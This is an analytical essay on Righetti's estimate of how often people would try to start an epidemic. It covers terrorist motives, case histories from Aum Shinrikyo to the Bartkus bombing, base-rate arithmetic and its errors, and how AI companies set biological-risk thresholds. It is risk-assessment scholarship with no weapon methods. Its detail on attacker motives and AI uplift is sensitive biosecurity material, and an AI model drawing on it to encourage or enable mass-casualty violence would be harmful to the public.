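Righetti calls his use of online communities highly imperfect, and his own figures show how unreliable it is. The misanthropy forums are 5–12% as large as the main environmental forum, but searches for misanthropy are 2.4 times as common as searches for the environment, so two measures of the same group differ at least twentyfold. His table also lists 1–4 million American misanthropes alone, far above the 450,000 he settles on for all the groups together. He may have discounted for trolls and casual members, but he does not show the calculation.

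The forums are also poor matches for the beliefs. One of the two he uses for misanthropy is about antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, which does not imply wanting living people to die. For deep ecology, the view that nature has value apart from its use to humans, he includes a forum for Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement.

Errors in the survey percentages may matter less, because they can cancel out. If 16% of American Muslims endorsed suicide bombing instead of the 8% Righetti uses, the same number of crimes would imply twice as many extremists, each half as likely to act. The errors cancel in the epidemic estimate only if a similar survey would exaggerate support for epidemics by the same factor, and he has no such survey.

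It is also doubtful whether conversion rates carry over from one ideology to another. Across the three movements he examines, the rates differ about 27-fold for crimes and 39-fold for attacks or killings. Both environmental rates fall outside the range he adopts, although radical environmentalism is one of the beliefs he wants to make estimates for. The British crime rate also appears to be wrong, since his source reports 4,481 charges for 2019–2022, which is more than 1,100 a year, not the 549 he uses. His figure for the share of British environmentalists who accept property damage and rioting comes from a poll of Americans.

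The movements also differ in how people come to act. Recruits to jihadist groups had an organisation to join and often friends already involved, which McCauley and Moskalenko consider important. A misanthrope on an internet forum may have neither. The acts in the table also don't match Righetti's threshold of a month's work on an epidemic weapon. People who were charged over a protest or travelled to join a group may have had no plan to kill civilians, and a count of killings leaves out failed attempts.

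Righetti thinks the method probably underestimates the true rate, because it excludes people who want to cause mass harm without an ideology, or who adopt one later to justify it. That fits the evidence that some people act without radical beliefs. But his assumption that 10–50% of attempts would aim at an epidemic could make the estimate too high. Far fewer than 1% of recorded terrorist attacks have been biological. People who want humanity to die out would presumably be more drawn to disease than other terrorists are, though nobody knows by how much. If 1% of their attempts aimed at an epidemic, the median estimate for all American adults would fall from one attempt every ten years to about one every 220.

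## Who seeks mass deaths, and why most attackers do not

How many violent extremists would choose to kill strangers in very large numbers, through an epidemic or any other means, depends on what they want violence to achieve. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave the best-known answer in 1975, when he told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (Los Angeles Times, 2008). Specialists were then arguing about whether terrorists could build a nuclear bomb. Jenkins later explained in The Washington Times (2007) that he had no expertise in bomb design, so he asked whether terrorists would want to use one.

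In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) concluded that most terrorists would not seek mass casualties, because such killing would not serve their goals and could turn the population against them. He thought hoaxes and small nuclear incidents were more likely than a nuclear explosion, since they could cause political trouble with little danger to the public. He still held this view in a report covered by the Los Angeles Times (1985), in which he argued that killing large numbers of people with chemical or biological weapons would not serve most groups' purposes.

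### Why terrorists hold back

In *The New Age of Terrorism*, Jenkins describes moral and practical restraints on terrorist violence. Terrorists had a self-image to protect and rules about how far they could go. They also feared that indiscriminate killing would split their group, alienate the people they claimed to represent and provoke a crackdown.

Political aims give groups practical reasons to avoid mass killing. The philosopher Émile Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by destroying society. Similarly, the Islamic State could not rule the Middle East after killing everyone in it. A contagious disease is an especially poor weapon for such groups because it could spread to their own supporters.

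Even attackers who want many deaths have reasons to prefer familiar methods. Guns, bombs and vehicles are easier to obtain and more predictable than a biological weapon, and they leave no doubt that an attack took place. Jenkins observes that terrorists may consider many methods but keep returning to common ones such as vehicle attacks. When analysts plan an attack as terrorists would, they find that some frightening operations would be unattractive to terrorists or hard to organise.

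Terrorists also leave some of their weapons unused. Jenkins gives the example of surface-to-air missiles, which some groups had owned for years without firing them at airliners outside war zones. The example is imperfect, since attackers fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, in 2002 and missed. But such attacks have been rare, even though Jenkins calls the missiles widely available.

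Jenkins never thought the restraints were permanent. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977), he warned that new kinds of adversary might appear, and he later decided that they had. The worst attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands on 9/11. He attributes this escalation to long and brutal conflicts, the departure of squeamish members from terrorist groups, competition for headlines, and ethnic and religious hatred that displaced political programmes. He later wrote that many terrorists want "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead", and added "although not all" in a 2006 version quoted in *Catastrophe Update*. He notes that even jihadists who seem ready to murder millions argue about whether they may kill Muslim bystanders and whether beheadings hurt their cause.

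If Jenkins is right, a change in motive can greatly raise death tolls without any new weapon. The 9/11 hijackers used knives and passenger aircraft, which had both been available for decades. There were also no more terrorist organisations than 10 or 20 years earlier, so on his account the difference was that some of them wanted to kill more people. However, his evidence for a trend is weak, because the size of a decade's worst attack depends largely on chance when the distribution is heavy-tailed. Three rising records in a row could be partly luck.

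### Motives that remove the restraints

The restraints have little force for someone who has no constituency and no plans for the world after the attack. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) studies the extreme case, a "small and distinct subset" of terrorists who want to make humanity extinct or cause a global collapse of civilisation. The paper considers it almost certain that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity because of despair, delusions or a private system of belief. But an individual would find it much harder than a group to do harm on that scale, and a group usually needs a shared ideology. Few ideologies call for everyone to die. This is an argument from plausibility, and the paper's "handful" is not an estimate.

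Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that could lead a group to seek such destruction. The most familiar is apocalyptic belief, which holds that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Most believers wait for God or some other outside force to destroy the world, and only those who think they must do it themselves are dangerous. Their examples include Heaven's Gate, an American group whose members killed only themselves.

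Some radical environmentalists believe that nature can flourish only if humanity or its civilisation disappears. RISE, a small American group of the 1970s, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola said he would press a button that killed him and millions of others, though he never attacked anyone. Other declarations may not be serious. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the Gaia Liberation Front, which called humanity a virus, but the group subtitled its statement of purpose "A Modest Proposal", after Jonathan Swift's satirical essay about eating children.

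The wider radical environmental movement has been far less violent than its language. Taylor (1998), in *Religion, Violence and Radical Environmentalism*, examined 18 years of activism and concluded that participants often talked of war and revolution but had not intended to kill or badly injure anyone. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* attributes more than 189 acts of arson and vandalism to the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front over three decades, with no deaths. That record suggests the attackers took care not to kill anyone. This is a reason to doubt that radical environmentalists belong in an estimate of potential mass killers, although Righetti includes their most extreme members.

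The third ideology is a form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality consists of reducing suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this view seems to require anyone who could destroy the world painlessly to do so, since nobody would be left to suffer. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted the idea as a plan of action.

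A person with no ideology may also want everyone dead. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres imagines that every person on Earth has a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. Anyone who wanted human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else's, which rules out most states and political terrorists. Torres finds individuals with private grudges especially worrying, such as the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. Their largest bombs, placed in a cafeteria with 488 students, failed. Torres thinks it plausible that the two would have pressed the button.

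Torres followed this paper in 2018 with a survey of real people who had wished for the death of humanity or the end of civilisation. One was Eric Harris, one of the Columbine attackers, who wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind. The survey is qualitative, so it shows that such people exist and that their reasons vary, but not how many there are.

Many more people would probably press a button to cause mass deaths than would spend months on an attack. Pressing the button takes no time or skill, but an attack takes sustained preparation, during which a person can lose interest, recover from a crisis or find another outlet. Technology that made an attack quicker and easier would narrow that gap.

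### Four cases and the choice of weapon

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of attackers who wanted deadlier weapons than they had. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that Aum had to set off the coming apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After failing to win seats in parliament, Aum turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a machine for causing earthquakes. In 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. If Aum had found an easier route to a deadlier weapon, it would very probably have taken it.

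Whether Aum wanted to kill everyone is less clear. Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religion, interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they expected outside forces to cause the apocalypse, and that they hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan. Ordinary members may not have known what their leader intended. But if Juergensmeyer is right, even Aum, the standard example of a group that wanted to end the world, did not want everyone to die.

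Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He wanted industrial civilisation to collapse but did not want humanity to die out. Torres reasons that people with such aims would avoid any weapon that might destroy nature, but might choose an engineered disease that wrecked the global economy. Kaczynski's conduct gives this only limited support. In 1979 he put a bomb on an airliner, which landed safely, but he aimed most of his bombs at one person at a time. He had the intelligence and patience for a long project, and his choices suggest that someone can hate a whole civilisation without seeking as many deaths as possible. But nobody knows what he would have done if he had been trained as a biologist.

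If Bruce Ivins was guilty, his case is the closest there is to a test of what a person with those skills would do. He was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, and the Justice Department concluded that he alone mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court weighed the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

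Investigators suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on. The letters announced the danger, and some told the reader to take penicillin, advice that someone trying to kill as many people as possible would be unlikely to give. If the investigators were right, Ivins could probably have killed more people and chose not to. Some people who use a biological weapon may want fear or attention more than deaths, as Jenkins would have expected.

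The fourth attacker came close to the type that Kallenborn and Ackerman had not found two years earlier. In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people and killing only himself. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) reports that a manifesto attributed to Bartkus called him a "promortalist". Promortalism is a fringe view that grew out of antinatalism, the case against having children, by way of efilism (from "life" spelled backwards). Efilism extends that case to every creature that can suffer and holds that all life should end. Promortalists add that death is better sooner than later, whether or not the victim agrees.

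Bartkus chose a target that symbolised the creation of life, although his beliefs would seem to favour the deadliest weapon available. He also wrote in his manifesto that death should be "preferably peaceful rather than some disease or accident". Taken literally, that would rule out an epidemic, but he was willing to use a bomb, which is not peaceful either. People with the same philosophy could disagree about whether a period of great suffering is acceptable if it ends all later suffering.

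### Nihilistic violent extremism

The FBI said that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations", and commentators linked his attack to others that seemed to have no aim beyond destruction. American officials now call such violence nihilistic violent extremism (NVE). According to Lawfare, the term first appeared in court documents in March 2025, in the case of a young man accused of murdering his parents as part of a plan to kill President Trump. The Justice Department applies it to crimes committed in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a desire for its collapse.

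Just Security objects that this definition covers too much and still misses many nihilistic attackers. Another Lawfare article calls the term an oxymoron, because a nihilist believes life has no purpose and so would have no political goals. Bartkus also fits the label badly, because efilists believe they have a moral duty to end suffering, as Baumgartner points out, whereas nihilists deny such duties exist. European governments have no common definition either, according to a Europol report that PERIL quotes in *How the NVE Tracker Defines NVE*.

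PERIL, an American group that researches extremism, keeps the most detailed public list. PERIL's *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* counts 210 plots and attacks in 33 countries between 2014 and mid-November 2026.

| Year | NVE plots and attacks worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 |
| 2024 | 24 |
| 2025 | 36 |
| 2026, to 16 November | 69 |

Some of this rise may come from better recording, since researchers and police had little reason to look for such cases before the category existed. Just Security cites a review that found more than two dozen American arrests from before then that would fit the category. NCITE (2025), a terrorism research centre in Nebraska, reports that the FBI had more than 250 open investigations. This figure is a poor count of would-be mass killers because many of the cases concern 764, an online network that exploits and coerces children.

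Manemann (2026), in *Eine neue Herausforderung für die Terrorismusbekämpfung*, writes that NVE networks aim above all to cause the greatest possible harm, though he warns against treating all their violence as terrorism. The death tolls are nevertheless modest. Police or others stopped about half of the 210 plots, and the remaining attacks killed 228 people, roughly two each. That is close to the Cato Institute's average of 2.3 deaths per American political killer, excluding those behind 9/11 and Oklahoma City. Cato's average leaves out attackers who killed nobody, so NVE attacks that kill anyone are probably somewhat deadlier, but not by orders of magnitude.

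Many of these attackers also want an audience. PERIL's *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026) covers 214 incidents, including attacks, extortion and coerced self-harm. It links about two-thirds of them to at least one of two online subcultures: true crime fans who treat mass killers as celebrities and make art about them, and people who share images of real deaths. A tenth of the incidents had links to both, but these accounted for 28% of the deaths. In these communities a high death toll can win admirers, whereas the terrorists Jenkins described feared that killing too many people would lose them support.

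Admiration for earlier killers might make people want to kill more victims, but it also gives them reasons to copy those killers' methods. Schools were the target in about 70% of the 214 plots and attacks on PERIL's list. A disease that doctors took weeks to recognise as deliberate would bring less immediate fame than a shooting. Juveniles were responsible for about four in ten of the incidents, and few teenagers have the training for more technical attacks. AI could partly make up for that lack of training without changing the attraction of copying earlier killers.

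*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that security services still most often ranked jihadist terrorism as the top threat. Jihadists usually have political and religious aims, so at least some of the older restraints still apply to them.

### Few who want it, or few who think it possible

Few people try to kill on a vast scale. This may be because very few want to, or because more want to but don't try because it looks impossible, which would be latent demand. The number of attempts alone cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose that in an average year five people try to cause an epidemic. They could be half of the 10 people who want to, or 1% of the 500 who want to. If a new tool then led half of all those who wanted an epidemic to try, attempts would stay at five in the first case but rise to 250 in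 the second.

The restraints Jenkins describes support the view that few people want to cause mass deaths. So does the fact that most attackers don't seem to seek the highest death toll that ordinary weapons allow. Thousands of biologists have had relevant skills for decades, yet very few have been suspected of using them to kill. But biologists are not a random sample of the population. If Amodei is right that people with the discipline and career needed to gain such skills are less likely to want to kill, the biologists' record is weak evidence of how less skilled people, who may soon have similar abilities, would behave.

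Aum, RISE and the Columbine attackers all wanted to kill far more people than they could, which suggests latent demand for mass killing. Kallenborn and Ackerman find that groups that wished to end humanity or civilisation also had ambitions vastly beyond their abilities. They rate the near-term danger as extremely low, largely because such an attack would take exceptional expertise and resources. Their assessment would be less reassuring if the task became easier. Torres adds that some people, such as negative utilitarians, might become dangerous only once suitable weapons were widely available. If so, they would not appear in the record of past attacks.

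Abandoned plans could help separate the two explanations. Someone who gives up on an exotic weapon and turns to a bomb, as at least 12 of the groups and individuals in Binder's data did, still wanted to attack and was probably put off by the difficulty. A person who gives up on violence altogether may have lost the desire to attack. Researchers could use police files, diaries and interviews with prisoners to learn how often each happens and whether the person had wanted hundreds of deaths or only a frightening weapon. Cases that reach the police are a biased sample, but researchers could at least compare people who dropped similar plans for different reasons.

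A change in how hard an attack seems would test this more directly. If latent demand is large, attempts should rise soon after people come to believe that a method is within reach, whether or not it is. The new attempts should come mainly from people who already had violent wishes, which their earlier writings or messages might confirm. If the belief spread widely and attempts did not rise, that would be good evidence that few people want such an attack. Publicity complicates the test because it can also inspire people who had never considered an attack.

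The history of vehicle attacks suggests that even an easy method may have to become familiar or admired before many people try it. Cars and lorries were common for decades before jihadists began regularly driving them into crowds in the 2010s, after propagandists had promoted the method and early attacks had shown what it could do.

The evidence best fits a mixture of the two explanations. Nearly all terrorists seem not to want deaths on the largest scale, while a very small number of people do and are held back mainly by difficulty. Nobody knows how many such people there are, and modellers have to guess how they would respond if attacks became easier. In Righetti's scenario, AI makes people without biology doctorates about ten times as likely to have the necessary laboratory skills, and the share of them who try doubles, while the share of biologists with doctorates who try stays the same.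 In the invented example, the corresponding change in attempts ranges from no increase to a fiftyfold increase, so his doubling assumes a fairly small pool of discouraged people.

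## Estimating how many people would try to start an epidemic

Righetti tries to estimate how many people would seek to cause mass deaths by starting an epidemic, alone or with a few others. His radicalisation rate is the share of a group who, in a given year, spend at least a month of serious effort trying to make an epidemic weapon. He chose a month because the laboratory work alone would take at least that long. The threshold excludes people who would welcome an epidemic but would not work towards one.

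Nobody has counted the people who would try to start an epidemic, so Righetti compares such attempts with reference classes, which are sets of better-documented events that he thinks are more common, less common or about as common. He also uses a survey of specialists and the belief-based method, which gave a median of about one attempt per 2.1 billion person-years. The rates in his main text and appendix differ by a factor of about thirty.

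### What other rare violence suggests

Righetti writes most of his rates as "one in N", and his "upper bound" and "lower bound" refer to N. A larger N means a lower rate, so his upper bound is the minimum rate. The table gives the bounds on the rate itself.

| Reference class | Events per person-year | How Righetti uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological plots not involving toxins, 1993–2024 | 1 in 100 million | Best guess |
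| Groups that might have sought an epidemic, 1970–2024 | 1 in 450 million | Minimum |
| Individuals with comparable wishes | 1 in 140 million to 1 in 800 million | Minimum, at the lower rate |
| Plots against US presidents since 1945 | 1 in 400 million | Best guess |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 1 in 3 million | Maximum |
| US mass shootings, 1976–2018 | 1 in 12 million (public ones: 1 in 66 million) | Maximum |
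| US serial killers | 1 in 3 million (1980s), 1 in 20 million (early 2010s) | Maximum |

Righetti bases the figure for biological plots on START's CBRN database, where he found 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. He could find education details for only about half of them, and at least half of those had a degree, so he estimates that six or seven of the 13 were graduates. Dividing that by 21 million science and engineering graduates over 30 years gives about one per 100 million person-years. Many of these plotters may never have wanted an epidemic, which would make the rate too high. But the database contains only three plots at the earliest stage, which suggests that it misses many others. Righetti thinks the two errors roughly cancel and treats the result as a best guess.

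Hadshar approached the same question by listing organisations that had sought CBRN weapons since 1970 and judging which would have tried to cause an epidemic if modern biology had made it feasible. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and RISE. Allowing for doubt and for education reduced the total to about 2.5 cases. Righetti treats the resulting rate as a minimum because Hadshar's list leaves out plots that never got far. It is less secure as a minimum for people acting alone, because the cases are organisations.

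He has the same difficulty with individuals. From the 15 people in Torres's survey who wanted humanity or civilisation to end, he picks three as close matches: Kaczynski, Eric Harris and Seiichi Endo, who worked on Aum's biological weapons. He then judges that between 0.5 and 3 science graduates in a generation would try to cause an epidemic if they could. But none of the three was a lone graduate trying to cause an epidemic. Kaczynski mostly attacked individuals, Harris was still at school, and Endo belonged to a large organisation.

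The maximums come from kinds of violence that Righetti considers at least ten times as common as attempts to start an epidemic. Airline pilots are the most informative group because every one of them can kill a planeload of people within minutes, so the rate at which they do so depends almost entirely on willingness. Righetti counts six cases among about 333,000 pilots over 54 years. The comparison is loose because airlines screen their pilots, and someone who crashes a plane may want to die more than to kill. Crashing a plane also takes far less than a month's work, which is one reason he expects epidemic attempts to be much rarer.

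The numbers of mass shootings and serial killings are weaker upper limits on the number of epidemic attempts than they appear. A shooting is counted only if the attacker shot several people, whereas a month of failed work would count as an epidemic attempt. Attempts at a very difficult crime could therefore outnumber completed cases of an easier one, even if fewer people wanted to commit the difficult crime.

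The list of plots against presidents avoids part of this problem because it includes failed plots. Righetti starts from 32 plots since 1945 and an average US adult population of 175 million. He suspects that fewer people want to cause an epidemic than want to kill a president. But killing a sitting president is also a very specific aim, and the list may omit other plots that took a month's work. He therefore leaves the rate unadjusted and calls it reasonably close to a best guess.

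Most of these calculations divide the number of past events by a recent population. American universities in the late 1970s produced only 35–40% as many science graduates a year as they do now, according to Righetti's figures. The true number of person-years is therefore smaller than he assumes, so the graduate rates going back to 1970 should be somewhat higher. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about which cases to count.

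### What specialists and forecasters guessed

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them what proportion of various groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create a contagious weapon meant to kill more than 10,000 people.

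| Group | Central answer | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 30 million |
| Non-experts | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million |

Both ranges span a factor of 1,000, and two people answered one in 1,000. Righetti estimates that the world has about 150,000 such biologists and 20 million other science and engineering graduates with enough money to make an attempt. The central answers would then mean 1.5 attempts a year by biologists and two by graduates, or about 100 in 30 years, whereas he counts two in the historical record.

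Righetti calls some of the answers unreasonably high, suspects that people misread the question, and uses the survey only as a maximum. His reasoning is partly circular, since he rejects the answers for disagreeing with what he already believed. Another question in the same survey gives a better reason to doubt them. According to Williams and colleagues, the median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. Using Righetti's estimates of the chance of success, 1.5 attempts a year by biologists alone would create an annual risk of an epidemic of about 4%, and he expects nearly all such epidemics to kill more than 100,000 people. Unless the specialists thought success far less likely than he does, their answers about intent are inconsistent with their answers about risk.

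It is also unclear whose guesses deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results of a trial of AI help with laboratory work better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. But that trial measured skill, and there is no comparable result for scoring either group's guesses about intent.

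### The adopted rates

Righetti gives the reference classes more weight than the survey and settles on a separate rate for each group.

| Group | People with enough money to try | Rate per million person-years | 90% credible interval | Attempts a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.03–3 | 0.045 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 | 0.6 |
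| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 0.003–0.3 | 2 |

A credible interval is a range that the estimator believes contains the true value with a stated probability. The interval for "others" looks like a mistake, because it is the same as the graduates' interval even though the rate for others is only a third as high. If it were centred on 0.01 the way the other intervals are centred on their rates, it would run from 0.001 to 0.1.

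The last column, which Righetti does not calculate, adds up to about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide. Most would come from people with no scientific training and almost no chance of success, so they add little to the estimated danger. But the total, equal to about 65 attempts in a 25-year generation, is hard to reconcile with his interviews, in which several specialists called such attempts plausible "once-in-a-generation" events.

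He sets the rate for biologists ten times as high as for other graduates, for three reasons. Biologists are more aware that an epidemic weapon is an option, they are more likely to try because they are more likely to succeed, and the main suspect in the anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was a microbiologist. Amodei suggests the opposite, that people with the necessary skills are less inclined to kill.

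The record cannot settle the disagreement. If there had been 150,000 such biologists throughout the past 30 years, that would be 4.5 million person-years, and Righetti's rate would predict 1.4 attempts. At that rate, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing no attempts. Counting Ivins as the only attempt would give a rate of 0.22 per million person-years, close to the adopted 0.3, but the anthrax letters were not an attempt to cause an epidemic.

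### Checking the divisions

The rate for graduates conflicts with Righetti's statement that epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than any of the kinds of violence he compares it with. At 0.03 per million person-years, a month-long attempt to cause an epidemic would be twice as common per person as a public mass shooting in the United States.

An error in the figure for presidential plots may explain much of this. There were about 79 years between 1945 and 2024, so the division is:

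175 million adults × 79 years ÷ 32 plots ≈ 430 million person-years per plot

In the appendix, Righetti correctly rounds this to one in 400 million. In the main text, he instead writes "~32 per 400M people-years" and gets about 0.1 attempts per million. The correct rate is about 0.0025 per million, so the main text's figure is 30 to 40 times too high. He seems to have treated 400 million as the total number of person-years, when it is already that total divided by 32.

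The main text has a smaller problem with the rate of biological plots. Righetti converts two attempts in 30 years to two per 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million. But 20 million graduates over 30 years add up to 600 million person-years, which would make the rate one per 300 million, a third of his figure.

He does not say how he combined these figures, but the rate he adopted, 0.03 per million, is almost exactly halfway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. If he chose it that way, correcting the presidential figure alone would lower the rate to about 0.005 per million, or one in 200 million. Correcting both figures would lower it to about one in 350 million.

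The appendix ends with a much lower rate, one in a billion, with a 90% interval from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The adopted graduate rate lies outside that interval. Righetti reached one in a billion by averaging the reference-class estimates with the belief-based estimate. He says 20 million potential attackers would then make one attempt every 25 years, but his rate implies one every 50 years (a billion divided by 20 million).

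| Rate for graduates | One attempt per | Attempts a year among 20 million | Attempts in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix's final estimate | 1 billion person-years | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Presidential plots, divided correctly | 400 million | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Two attempts in 30 years | 300 million | 0.07 | 2 |
| Biological plots, as in the main text | 100 million | 0.2 | 6 |
| Adopted rate | 33 million | 0.6 | 18 |
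| Presidential plots, as in the main text | 12.5 million | 1.6 | 48 |

GovAI, the research organisation that published the estimate, does not appear to have issued a correction or an explanation as of November 2026.

The choice of rate matters because the rest of the estimate is multiplied by it. Using the appendix's rate instead of the adopted one would cut the estimated risk from graduates to about a thirtieth. Righetti calculates that raising the graduates' rate to one per million would instead increase expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to as many as 33,000, even if attackers' capabilities stayed the same.

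Righetti's historical evidence best supports a rate between one in 200 million and one in 450 million, or one attempt by a graduate every 10 to 22 years. The appendix's lower figure is still possible, since an average of 0.6 attempts in 30 years would produce two or more about one time in eight. The adopted rate of 0.03 could be right only if the record misses about eight of every nine attempts. That is conceivable, since some specialists thought the public record understated ricin cases by a factor of more than 30. But Righetti had already considered undocumented cases when he settled on two attempts in 30 years, and judged that they were roughly offset by plotters who would never have chosen a virus. To defend the adopted rate, he would need to argue that there were many more hidden attempts than he had allowed for.

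### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to read a draft and make their own estimates. The specialists included Gary Ackerman, co-author of *Existential Terrorism*. He asked the reviewers to spend about five hours on the task and give a 90% range for each factor. For graduates, the superforecasters' median range was 0.01 to 1 attempts per million person-years, about three times as high as his. He reports no notable difference between his range and the specialists'.

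This agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning. He acknowledges that giving them more information also risked anchoring them to his numbers. Respondents to the larger survey had not seen his estimates, and their central answer for biologists was more than 30 times the rate he adopted. If the draft contained the mistaken presidential figure, the reviewers may have relied on it too.

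The reviewers agreed little about the reasons. Four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to radicalise, and one of them mentioned these people's financial success and weaker attachment to religious extremism. Two argued the opposite. One reviewer thought the personalities of high-level scientists might make them more susceptible, and another comment was that cuts to American science funding could have raised the risk. Reviewers also disagreed about people without science degrees. One thought it extremely unlikely that they would make any serious attempt, while another objected to giving them a rate 30 times lower than that of biologists.

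### Whether to put a number on intent

Specialists have long disagreed about whether numerical risk assessment suits terrorism. Righetti notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached very different conclusions with similar models. If the answer depends mainly on who supplies the inputs, a formula may only make a personal opinion look like a measurement. Some risk researchers therefore recommend a "semi-quantitative" approach, in which analysts give numbers but also rely heavily on written argument.

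The objection is particularly strong for probabilities this small. People have little feel for the difference between one in 10 million and one in a billion, and no experience that would correct their guesses. Righetti gave his reviewers a list of familiar probabilities as a guide, such as the chance that a random American is a neurosurgeon (one in 60,000). The rarest items, including being struck by lightning in a given year, had a chance of one in a million. That is about 30 times the rate he adopted for graduates, so everything on the list was far more likely than what the reviewers had to judge.

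A single rate also leaves out people who might try only if an attack seemed easier. Righetti suggests that future models should formally link motive and difficulty. Until one does, a rate based on past attempts applies only while an epidemic weapon seems about as hard to make as it did at the time of those attempts.

Anyone who says that a new tool makes an epidemic attack more likely, or that the danger is negligible, is assuming some rate of attempts, even if they don't give a number. "Rare" could describe either 0.02 or 0.6 attempts a year, and those rates would call for different policies. Publishing the numbers also lets other people find mistakes. If Righetti had written only that few people want to cause an epidemic, nobody could have noticed that the figures in his main text and appendix differ by a factor of 30.

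There is therefore a stronger case for making an estimate than for relying on this one. Righetti doubts that further research will narrow the range much, though he thinks government agencies with private information could narrow it more. Police and intelligence services could count the people they know to have spent at least a month working on any biological weapon, including those they stopped without a public prosecution. Even a rough total would help show whether the public record misses half of all attempts or nearly all of them.

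## Models that change only capability

Most work on AI and terrorism is about what a person could do with AI's help. It either ignores willingness to attack or assumes it is constant, so it does not address whether rates based on past violence would stay the same once AI could help attackers.

### What company thresholds measure

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities would lead them to add safeguards to a model. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic set its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use them. It reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, which includes people who would never want to attack.

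Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern", and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company has promised since version 3.0 to keep a set level of protection on any model that reaches its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

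OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and in May OpenAI (2026) said it was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI also evaluates how likely severe harm would be once people are using a model, which leaves room for a judgement about motive, but the levels themselves describe what the model can do. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, it cited test results and expert assessments.

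Persuasion is the ability most clearly connected to demand, and OpenAI handles it outside the framework, through rules for how its models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures mostly concern political influence rather than the risk that a chatbot could make an angry person more willing to kill.

The thresholds can be vague even as measures of capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High level for biology and chemistry could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Of the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's estimate, 0.01% would be 2,000 people.

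The most direct test of capability is an uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a task with and without an AI system. Righetti's AI scenario assumes a trial in which one hundred science graduates spend three months on a demanding laboratory task, half of them with the best available AI, and the organisers pay both groups for success. The payment gives everyone a similar reason to work hard, so a difference in results should come from the AI's help. Because the payment supplies the motive, the trial could not show whether an AI system makes anyone more willing to attack.

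Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses a different kind of threshold for cyber attacks, which a model reaches when it gives enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends partly on how many people attack, so motive counts in principle. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's threshold.

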